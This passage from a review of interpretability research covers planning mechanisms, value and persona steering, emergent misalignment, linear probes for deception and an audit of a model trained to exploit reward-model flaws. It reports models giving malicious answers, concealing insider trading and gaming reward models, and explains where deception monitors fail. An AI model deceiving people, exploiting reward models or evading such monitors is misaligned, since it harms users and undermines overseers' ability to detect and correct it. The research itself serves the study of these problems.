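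1. Weights that respond to boxes and targets activate path channels on nearby squares.
2. Small grids of weights, called plan extension kernels, spread this activation from square to square. They extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same kernels carry these back along the path and erase its last few steps, which lets another route grow. This is a form of backtracking.
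4. If two directions compete on one square, their channels inhibit each other until the stronger one wins.

Suppose a box needs six pushes along a corridor, and each update extends both ends of the path by one square. The path starts with the first and sixth pushes, adds the second and fifth after one update, and is complete after two. A route of ten pushes would take four updates. So the shorter route usually connects first and suppresses the longer one, even though no channel measures length.

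Taufeeque and colleagues tested a surprising prediction of this account. They started the network with two half-drawn routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer route, but it chose the shorter one when they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one. The account also led to a repair for a failure on boards much larger than those used in training, where activation faded before the two ends of a path could meet. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide, compared with 15 before.

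They tested the backtracking step by making negative activations positive. In channels that store moves more than about ten steps away, this stopped the neighbouring part of the path from fading in 85% of cases. In channels for nearer moves, it did so in 49% of cases, perhaps because negative activations there also help the network choose between directions.

Reading the weights also changed the answer to whether the network searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues thought, with low confidence, that it did not, because they had found no sign of two plans existing at once or of a way to choose between them. The later analysis found both. It also gave better control over the agent. Editing the agent-movement channels changed its move as intended in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for the earlier probe, which had put weight on channels that merely correlated with the plan.

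By the standard used for modular addition, this comes close to a full explanation. Four more networks trained from different random seeds developed the same kinds of channels and kernels. But 21 channels still have no label, and some behaviour remains unexplained. The network sometimes moves one box part of the way, goes to a second and then returns to the first, and nobody knows what triggers the switch. Moving the agent by a single square can also change which plan the network selects, for no apparent reason.

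The plan depends on well over half of the network's channels. Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, leaving the network to recompute what it could from the current board, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, while erasing the 37 non-path channels lowered it by 10.5%. The plan could still be explained because many channels do the same job, the same kernels apply on every square, and each channel is laid out like the board, so a person can look at it and see a path.

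### Looking ahead in chess

Researchers know less about a larger network that plays chess. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, without the engine's separate search program. The network is a transformer with 109 million weights that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. In one puzzle, White wins by giving up a knight on g6, because after a pawn takes it, a rook can checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of moving the knight to g6.

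Jenner and colleagues patched in activations from a slightly altered board, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the unrelated squares averaged 0.55. One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting only that head's attention weight between the two squares to zero, one of about 1.5 million attention weights, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

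This locates part of the look-ahead precisely, but it doesn't explain how the network finds the third move or compares it with alternatives. The puzzles were also selected to be ones that this network solved and a weaker version did not. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that this varies a lot with the position. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), habits that the network learned in training can override even a working look-ahead mechanism and determine the move instead.

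### Choosing "rabbit" before writing the line

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended "like a starving rabbit".

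Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "rabbit" back through features learned by a type of transcoder and found that the choice of rhyme began at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise the line and select a rhyme only at the end.

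Interventions at the line break supported this. Suppressing the "rabbit" features and activating features for a different word changed the ending, and the same intervention at any other token had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which made the model more likely to write "like". Suppressing "rabbit" changed the middle of the line to suit "habit". When the researchers injected "green" into a poem about moonlight, the model wrote about a meadow instead of a peaceful night. The result therefore meets both of the conditions that Hanna and Ameisen based on it.

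The explanation of planning is still partial. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because their transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Their method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the attention heads attend to particular tokens.

### One word ahead in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba, using versions with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They began with an easier task, choosing between "a" and "an" to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose correctly, a model must already represent the word that comes after the article, "accountant".

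All the models usually wrote "a" where it was correct. Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the two smallest never did. Smaller models could often produce the right answer but failed to choose an earlier word that fit it. In a similar task, some correctly calculated that one dog was left but wrote "there are 1 dog".

In the models that succeeded, features for "accountant" were already active before the article. Setting them to zero made the model worse at choosing "an". Raising them to five times their normal strength greatly improved the choice of "an" in examples a model had got wrong, even in models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Neither change had much effect where the right answer was "a", presumably because "a" is the default and needs no plan.

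The "accountant" features work largely through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an", rather than by directly raising the score of "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by freezing all the other features, so that the "accountant" features could affect the output only directly. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the features now hurt as often as it helped.

They found much less planning in couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. It wrote most of the second line without using the rhyme. Then features that detect the approaching end of a line made attention heads attend to the end of the first line and retrieve its sound. Replacing the sound features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet changed the rhyme to the new sound about 40% of the time in the larger models, so the models met the first condition. But the sound of a rhyme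 is already in the first line, so a model can meet this condition by retrieving that sound.

For the second condition, Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a line written while the model was steered toward the new sound led up to that sound better than the original line did. They removed the last word of each line and had the steered model supply an ending. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often after either line, so the new line did not seem to lead up to its ending. Hanna and Ameisen did find occasional planning a few words ahead. For instance, a feature for "night" could become active early enough for the model to write "in the night".

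The models did not reuse one planning circuit for all these tasks. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model learns each kind of planning separately, when doing so reduces its training loss enough to be worth the capacity. If so, whether planning is localized in a model has no general answer. Finding a compact mechanism for choosing "an" would not let us infer how the same model plans a poem or a program.

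### Heads that matter only together

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared 14 models from three families on couplets, and measured separately whether a model represents the coming rhyme at the line break and whether it uses that representation there. Probes could read the rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family, and the signal generally grew with model size.

To see whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced the activation at one token with the activation from a prompt that called for a different rhyme. After a first line ending in "fright", for example, a model given the activation for "fear" might end its second line with "appear". They counted how often the second line ended with the new rhyme.

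Of the 14 models, only Google's Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Replacing its whole activation there at the best layer produced the new rhyme 63% of the time. In the other 13 models this did little or nothing, while replacing the activation at the last word of the first line usually worked well. These models retrieve the rhyme from that word when producing it. The probes had found information at the line break, but most of the models did not use it from there.

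Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that bring the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. They replaced the output of each head in 19 layers, one head at a time, and found no measurable effect. On its own, this result could suggest that the mechanism is spread over many heads.

Instead, they ranked the heads by how strongly each attends from the line break to the last word of the first line, then replaced the outputs of the top few together.

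| What Ma and Rui replaced at the line break | Second lines with the new rhyme |
|---|---|
| Any single head | no measurable effect |
| Top one, two or three heads | near zero |
| Top five heads | 46% |
| Top five heads, changed only through the last word | 57% |
| The whole activation at the best layer | 63% |

The fourth row comes from a stricter test. Ma and Rui changed only the last word's activation and recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break. They then put only those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This produced about 90% of the effect of replacing everything. Using the top ten or fifteen heads worked less well than using five, and random sets of heads had no effect.

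A simple vote would produce this pattern. Suppose each of the five heads casts one vote for the original rhyme, and the rest of the model casts two. If a researcher switches three heads to the new rhyme, the original still wins four to three. If all five are switched, the new rhyme wins five to two. Each head contributes equally, but switching them one at a time would never change the outcome.

The participation ratio would be useless here, and Bair and colleagues' search for mathematics heads would probably fail too, because neither is suited to heads that matter only in combination. Ma and Rui succeeded because attention weights helped them guess which heads to combine. A compact skill may therefore look distributed because nobody has guessed the right combination.

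These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, and the main result of 63% has a confidence interval from 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui also replaced the heads' outputs instead of removing them, so Gemma might still be able to rhyme without these heads by looking back at the rhyming word. The five heads explain how a sound reaches the line break, but not how the model then composes a line that ends with that sound.

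### Do methods that work for facts fail for planning?

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) argues that planning needs different tools from factual recall. Jacopin studied rhyming in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and uses "prolepsis" to mean that a model commits to an answer early and no later layer corrects it.

Six standard methods, including steering and activation patching, never changed the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B to the intended word. Steering worked on facts, where a direction computed from two countries changed "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39.3%. The same procedure gave less than 0.5% for each of 20 groups of rhymes. Only interventions on transcoder features produced the intended rhyme. Suppressing the features for words like "about" and injecting one for "around" raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million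 to 46%.

Jacopin concludes that the models store facts as directions in the residual stream but encode rhyme plans differently. This doesn't follow, because injecting a transcoder feature also adds a direction to the residual stream. The experiments suggest that the other methods failed to find a suitable direction, perhaps because Jacopin intervened at the wrong token, the last one in the prompt. Ma and Rui instead patched the last word of the first line in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which changed the rhyme more than half of the time.

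The location also affects whether this counts as planning. Jacopin first presented the result as a replication of the planning site in Claude, but corrected this in July 2026 after further experiments showed that the line break had no causal effect in these small models. The intervention that works is at the last token before the rhyming word and changes the next word, which is too late to count as planning under Hanna and Ameisen's first condition.

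The comparison with facts is still useful as a warning. If a method fails to change a behaviour, the behaviour may be spread out, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong token, layer or direction.

### Agents that plan over many steps

The plans that matter most for safety are longer than a line of poetry. An AI agent may read files, edit code and run tests for dozens of steps before it finishes a task. Researchers have begun to study the internals of such agents, mostly with probes.

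In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 runs of two models on real programming tasks. Probes could predict whether the current program would pass its tests. Given a random passing case and a random failing one, the best probe scored the passing one higher 83% of the time. Other probes did better than chance at predicting the program's state up to about 25 steps later. Silva and colleagues describe this as the agent anticipating programs it has not yet written.

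The probe's success could have less interesting explanations. The median run contained only two edits, and the program's state stays the same between edits, so a probe that reads the current state will often be right about the state 25 steps later. A probe could also pick up how hard the task is. Probes alone can't show which explanation is right. The same limit applies to *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026), which reports that an agent's activations predict what it will soon need to remember, and describes its claims as predictive rather than causal.

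One study that does intervene is *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which had three language models navigate a partly hidden 5 × 5 grid and shop on a simulated website. The models often went round in circles. The study trained probes to read how good each action was, measured in the grid by the remaining distance to the goal. In 34% to 58% of grid states, the probe identified the best move while the model preferred a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%.

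This gap probably overstates how much the models know, because the probe learned from the correct answers and the models did not. Pushing activations along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects on decisions. Luo and colleagues got better results by measuring how activations differ when the values of actions differ, and steering along that difference.

The direction a probe uses to read a value can differ from the direction the activations move when that value changes. Suppose two neurons have activations $(v + n,\ n)$, where $v$ is the value of an action and $n$ is something unrelated. A probe can recover $v$ exactly by subtracting the second activation from the first, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. But when $v$ rises by 1, the activations move by $(1, 0)$. Steering along the probe's direction therefore also changes the second neuron, as if $n$ had changed.

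This method raised the largest model's average reward on the shopping task from 0.358 to 0.452. Luo and colleagues therefore found a useful control point, but they did not explain how the model works out the value of an action or why it so often acts against that value.

Much of an agent's long-range planning may not be in its activations at any one moment. Current agents write out plans and reasoning as text, then read them back at later steps. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probed models that reason this way and found that their activations mainly support the next few steps and contain little about the whole route. If that holds for agents, a long plan is distributed over many separate runs of the model, connected by text, and counting heads or neurons would not measure that distribution.

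Anyone can read a plan that a model writes out, so some long plans are easier to follow than a rhyme the model plans internally. To explain these long plans mechanistically, researchers would also need to know how the model chooses what to write, how the written plan affects an action forty steps later, and when the model departs from it. So far they have explained how a small network finds a path for a box and, in part, how a language model chooses a word.

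## Do values, honesty and character traits have a location in language models?

Values and character traits are harder to measure than plans, which researchers can check against what the model does next. This is because both are tendencies that appear over many answers, and no single token becomes more likely whenever a model is kind or honest. In most studies, researchers therefore have another language model judge whether each answer shows the trait. They then compare the activations behind answers that show it with those behind answers that don't, and look for a direction that separates the two. Such a direction may be enough to read out or steer a trait, but it doesn't show the algorithm that produces it.

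### Ten human values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz divided human values into ten kinds, including benevolence, power, security and tradition. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones opposite. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for all ten in Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and several other models, to find out whether a model uses the same mechanism when it expresses a value unprompted as when it is told to.

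They took 26,334 questions from real conversations and collected answers with and without an instruction to prioritise a particular value. Another model sorted the answers into those that expressed the value, $R_+$, and those that did not, $R_-$. If $\bar{a}(r)$ is the activation at some layer, averaged over the tokens of answer $r$, the direction for the value is

$$v = \frac{1}{|R_+|}\sum_{r \in R_+} \bar{a}(r) \;-\; \frac{1}{|R_-|}\sum_{r \in R_-} \bar{a}(r).$$

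The answers without an instruction give an intrinsic vector for each value, and the answers with one give a prompted vector. The two vectors partly overlap. For example, if the intrinsic vector were $(4, 1)$ and the prompted vector were $(4, -1)$, they would share the first coordinate and differ in the second.

To see which part matters, Han and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B with each full vector, and then with only the part of each that doesn't overlap with the other. The table shows how much the target value rose, averaged over the ten values and five languages.

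| Vector added | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Written answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic without the overlap | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted without the overlap | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Each vector lost about half its effect in written answers, but on the questionnaire the prompted vector kept nearly three quarters. Han and colleagues think this is partly because the prompted vector, which comes from asking a model to hold a value such as benevolence, also encodes a general tendency to follow instructions. When they subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one for each of the ten values, the differences pointed in similar directions. Steering along the average difference also made the model better at following instructions about grammatical gender in translations.

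They also looked for the MLP neurons behind these directions. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so they selected the neurons whose fixed vectors lay closest to the plane of the two value vectors. Amplifying the neurons aligned with the shared direction made the model express the value more. According to automatically generated descriptions, some of the shared neurons for security respond to institutional risk and safety.

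The ten shared directions form a rough version of Schwartz's circle, but a model could learn which values go together from what people write, without holding any of them. The study succeeds at steering and identifies some of the parts involved, but it doesn't explain how a model chooses between conflicting values.

### Editing values through neurons

Steering one value often changes others. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, tried to reduce this by changing selected neurons instead of adding a direction to the whole residual stream. They trained a probe for each of Schwartz's values and chose the 3% of neurons in each edited layer whose output vectors were most aligned with the probe's direction or most opposed to it. If $m$ is a neuron's activation and $s$ is its alignment with the value, the edited activation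 is

$$m' = m\,\big(1 + \operatorname{sign}(m)\operatorname{sign}(s)\,\beta\big).$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, the edit raises an aligned neuron's activation from 2 to 3.8, because a positive activation promotes the value. An activation of −2 in the same neuron opposes the value, so the edit shrinks it to −0.2.

Yang and colleagues edited layers 11 to 26 of Llama-3-8B. Each layer has 14,336 neurons, so 3% of the neurons in these layers is about 6,900 for one value. The share of answers that favoured achievement rose from 6% to 52%, compared with 28% for an earlier method that steers with a direction. Editing random neurons had almost no effect. The average score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU fell from 65.7% to 64.1%.

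The leakage ratio measures the effect on other values. If steering towards achievement raises power by 10 points, and steering towards power itself raises it by 40, the leakage is 0.25. The average was 0.673 for the earlier method and 0.402 for neuron editing. The improvement is smaller than these averages suggest, because neuron editing also has larger intended effects, which are the denominator. For achievement, the intended gain was 46 points instead of 22, so the ratio would have roughly halved even if the unintended change had stayed the same.

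Some of the leakage may also come from the test. Its questions ask whether someone should take an action that fits the value, and a balanced answer counts as not expressing it. An edit that made the model more likely to say yes would therefore raise the scores for several values at once. But real overlap between values is also likely. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (2025) found overlapping activations for some ethical views, such as moral nihilism and utilitarianism, and more distinct ones for political ideologies. Neuron editing also succeeds at steering, but even in its best results, changing one value changes others.

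### A "value" that means expected reward

A third study uses "value" in the reinforcement learning sense, which is unrelated to moral values. The value of a situation is the reward that an agent can expect from it. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) give a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the value of a half-finished answer is the probability that the model will end up being right.

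Xu and colleagues trained a probe to predict this probability, then removed its least important inputs. The probe worked about as well with under 1% of its inputs left. They call the remaining inputs "value neurons", although each is a coordinate of the residual stream rather than an MLP neuron. They also found "dopamine neurons", which track changes in the expected reward, such as the change of +0.5 when a paragraph of reasoning raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8.

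A few coordinates can be enough for a prediction even when the others also hold the information. If a thousand coordinates each held a noisy copy, a small group might predict nearly as well as all of them. The predictions are also fairly weak before the model starts to answer. Given a random question that a model would get right and a random one that it would get wrong, the probe ranked them correctly 67% of the time on average, compared with 62% when using only the length of the question.

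In ablation tests on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, setting 1% of the coordinates in one layer (about 36) to zero lowered accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing random coordinates had almost no effect. In the one layer tested on other tasks, accuracy also fell on other reasoning tasks but changed little on factual questions.

This shows that the model needs those coordinates to reason, but perhaps not because they represent expected reward. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the coordinates they selected may overlap with ones that have unusually large activations, and removing those could disrupt reasoning for other reasons. They have read out expected success from the model but haven't explained how the model estimates it.

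### How to compute a persona vector

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which apply the same subtraction to character traits. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe the procedure:

1. Write five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions that the model reads before a conversation. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait, and the other suppresses it.
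2. Write 20 questions whose answers are likely to reveal the trait, and have the model answer each one under all ten prompts. This gives 200 answers.
3. At each layer, average the activations over the tokens of each answer.
4. Subtract the average for the suppressing prompts from the average for the encouraging ones.

This gives one vector $v$ per layer. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activations strengthens the trait if $\alpha$ is positive and weakens it if $\alpha$ is negative.

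Chen and colleagues tested persona vectors for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), and were able to steer all three traits with them. When further training changed a model's character, its activations also shifted along the matching vector, so the vectors could help developers notice unwanted changes.

The method is easy to repeat, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied it to 240 traits. But a trait can have more than one vector. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) obtained vectors for the same traits from descriptions, dialogues and stories. Vectors from different sources were more than 60° apart, yet all three kinds could steer the model. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for general roles such as a sceptic or a judge reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built vector in one model and 98% as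 much in another, despite pointing in quite different directions. So a direction that controls sycophancy isn't necessarily the one the model uses to represent it.

Steering can also do damage that common tests miss. Izawa and colleagues found that pushing a model hard towards a trait made its writing incoherent, while its MMLU score usually changed by less than half a percentage point. Han and colleagues used MMLU to decide how strongly to steer, and Yang and colleagues used it, along with a grammar test, to check for side effects. These checks could miss answers that no longer make sense.

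### Three heads or hundreds of features

Izawa and colleagues also looked for the parts of a model that produce these vectors. In Qwen2.5-7B, the persona direction changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply after the attention heads in layer 20, and then stayed almost constant. Three of that layer's 28 heads contributed most of the change. Steering only those three heads changed the model's character with less damage to its writing than steering the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B had three such heads in layer 14.

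The same heads were important for all six characters tested, from evil to humorous. So although this result looks like strong component localization, the heads are better candidates for a general mechanism of style than for the location of any one trait. As the experiments on truthfulness showed, successfully steering a behaviour at a head is weak evidence that the behaviour originates there.

At the level of features, character looks much less compact. In *Persona Subgraphs*, Murugan used sparse autoencoders to study eight characters in Gemma-2-2B. On average, the characters shared only 21.3% of their features, and each had between 620 and 1,369 of its own, mostly in layers 21 to 24. Izawa and colleagues studied a different model, but both results could hold even in the same model, because a few heads could write one signal that hundreds of later features respond to. Still, whether character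 looks localized depends on whether one counts heads or features.

### Narrow training, broad harm

Emergent misalignment is the most studied change of character in a language model. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect mostly disappeared, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain it.

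In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after training models on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, they measured the activity of 2.1 million sparse autoencoder features before and after this training. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers without making too many answers incoherent.

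The strongest of the ten, called the toxic persona feature, is active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The rise in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the study. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, but misaligned answers didn't appear until 25% were bad for health advice and 75% for code.

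The proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. A malicious character is likely to give bad advice, so making that character more active helps the model reproduce the bad examples. But the character also does other harmful things, so the model becomes harmful in general.

Later studies support parts of this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports related features in four open-weight models. Steering with single features made aligned models misaligned at rates of up to 62% and returned misaligned models almost to normal.

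The most direct test is in Nadaf (2026), *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on identical answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious, so any difference in activations came from the description. The differences for four unrelated subjects lay in similar subspaces, which existed before any harmful training.

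Nadaf then removed this subspace from the activations throughout training on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the subspace's signal to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. However, the prevention result is less specific than it looks, because the model also failed to learn to give the bad advice and so had nothing to generalise from.

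Removing the tendency after training was harder. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the weights, and none worked. In the clearest case, about 97% of the signal reappeared in the subspace that the edit had cleared. The subspace is an effective place to intervene during training, but other parts of the model must be involved in writing to it.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for some of those parts. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far patching a head's output into the original model moved that model's activations towards misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in every copy. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model.

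| Misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before replacement | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Random heads replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |

The five heads clearly matter, although the test used only nine prompts. They account for roughly three quarters of the misalignment in two copies and much less in the medical one, where replacing random heads also helped a little. Haseeb and Tahir don't claim to have found a complete circuit. A head's output reflects changes in earlier layers, so these heads may only pass on what other parts have computed.

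### Evidence against a single cause

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that models trained on different bad examples misbehave in different ways. Models trained on insecure code talked more about control and violating privacy, while models trained on bad advice gave more harmful advice. If one direction caused emergent misalignment, these models should differ at most in how much they misbehave. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm could cause factual errors. No model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the effect of any one feature.

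Honesty can also recover while other problems remain. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with an honesty direction from the original model raised the honesty score to 79.4%, but 24.2% of answers were still misaligned. If the same change caused both dishonesty and harmfulness, one would expect them to recover together.

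Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) doubt that the internal evidence is reliable. In *An Emergent Mirage*, they trained models back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour. They found emergent misalignment, but the internal changes that earlier studies had linked to it did not consistently track how the models behaved. Models also seemed to recover quickly when trained on good examples, but most of this effect vanished once the researchers controlled for answer length.

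How a model represented a question before the harmful training may affect whether it answers that question badly afterwards. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict a model's later alignment scores using only its earlier activations on the test questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) investigates whether the harm spreads to questions that the original model already represented as similar to the training examples. This and the persona account could both be true, since a shared character might be one reason a model represents two situations as similar.

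In November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still described the cause of emergent misalignment's broad effect as contested. It proposes measuring eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, because a single rate can hide differences between models. Researchers can detect and steer emergent misalignment, and they have a plausible partial explanation of why training produces it. But they can't explain the steps by which an active persona feature leads a model to give a malicious answer to a question about dinner.

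### Probes for deception

An honesty direction could also warn people when a model is lying. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B after it was told to be honest or deceptive, then tested them in situations where the model deceived people without being told to, such as by concealing insider trading. Depending on the test, the probe scored a random deceptive answer higher than a random honest one between 96% and 99.9% of the time (an AUC of 0.96 to 0.999, where 0.5 is chance).

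Those are excellent readout scores, and the probes had transferred from instructed lies to spontaneous ones. Later tests were less encouraging. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that probes made from a pair of instructions and a simple dataset can miss even straightforward deception and flag honest answers as deceptive. The best single probe they found improved the AUC by only 0.032, compared with 0.108 when they chose a different probe for each type of deception.

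The second figure is optimistic because the best probe for each type of deception was chosen after the results were known. The paper's experiments with synthetic data suggest that a similar gain is possible if one knows in advance which type to expect, but someone monitoring a model for unknown forms of deception wouldn't know this. The choice of instructions used to train a probe explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, so a probe's score depends heavily on how its makers elicited the lies.

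False statements that aren't lies cause another problem. A model playing someone who believes the Earth is flat will write false sentences, but the character isn't trying to deceive anyone. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes, including one from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, on characters with false beliefs, and reports that role-play makes such detectors fail. All eight were linear and differed mainly in their training data. If lies and falsehoods always occur together in that data, a probe can learn to detect either one. It is also unclear whether deception is a single thing that a probe could find.

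As with the value of an agent's actions, being able to detect deception doesn't guarantee being able to control it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found this when it compared instructed and spontaneous deception using both probes and steering.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Goals are harder still, because a model may pursue the same goal through many different behaviours. The best-known experiment is an audit that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025. They taught a model about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited flaws that it had been taught about but not trained to exploit. This suggests that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, not just a list of habits.

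Four teams who knew nothing about this training then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth team failed; it could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

Interpretability gave investigators clues about what to look for, such as features related to reward models. But the successful teams also had the training data, so the comparison can't show how far they would have got from the model's internals alone. Of the five degrees of success, the audit is closest to reading out, because the teams identified the objective without explaining how the model stored it or used it to choose an answer.

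Wang and colleagues at OpenAI point out that they already knew what the misaligned behaviour was and had questions that reliably produced it, which made their case easier than that of an auditor who has to discover the problem first.

### What decides when a trait appears?

A simple example shows how a trait can be easy to control and still hard to explain. Suppose that in a conversation $x$, a language model adds $g(x)\,v$ to its activations, where $v$ is a fixed direction for sycophancy and $g(x)$ is a number that sets how sycophantic the model is. Researchers can estimate $v$ by subtracting average activations, read $g(x)$ by measuring the activations along $v$, and override it by adding more of $v$. They can do all this without knowing how the model computes $g(x)$. That computation might depend on the user's tone, a claim made ten messages earlier and what the model knows about the subject,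 and it could involve most of the network.

*Tracing the Persona Circuit* (2026) makes a start on this problem for characters that a user asks a model to play. It describes three broad stages, in which the model gathers clues about the character, combines them into a stable representation and then turns this into words. In long conversations, models often drift back to their usual assistant style. According to the study, this tends to happen when the signal for the character is present but too weak to overcome the default. This result comes closer to an explanation than the others on character because it gives some indication of when a trait will fail to appear. But a tendency acquired in training, unlike a requested character, doesn't come from instructions that researchers can point to in the text.

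Steering at a control point doesn't work for every trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested persona vectors for 53 traits in two models. Some traits were already present, steering could bring out others, and still others resisted it. Refusal, the earlier example of a control point, can be steered, though later work found that it involves more than a single direction. For many traits, researchers have found a direction $v$ that steers the model, but they can't yet explain how the model computes $g(x)$.

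## Are alignment-relevant properties spread out by their nature?

Researchers may know less about honesty and values than about modular addition because they haven't found the right units yet. Or these properties may be impossible to localize to a few units, in which case better tools would help much less. The arguments for this second view come mostly from philosophy and the study of complex systems.

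### The category-mistake argument

A bank account is overdrawn when its owner has taken out more than went in. Being overdrawn is a relation between two sums, and the bank's computer may or may not also store an "overdrawn" flag. Failing to find a flag in its memory wouldn't show that the account was in credit.

Deception is relational in a similar way. Lewis Smith and a co-author, in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, point out that to call a system strategically deceptive is to attribute mental states to it, such as beliefs about what other people think. They call this an intentional description. Mechanistic interpretability produces algorithmic descriptions, which give the steps from input to output. Their argument is roughly this:

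1. Strategic deception is a relation between what a system believes, what it says and what it aims at.
2. A relation between several states need not be a further state with its own counterpart inside the system.
3. So researchers can't assume that a network contains a variable for deception, however well they understand its algorithms.

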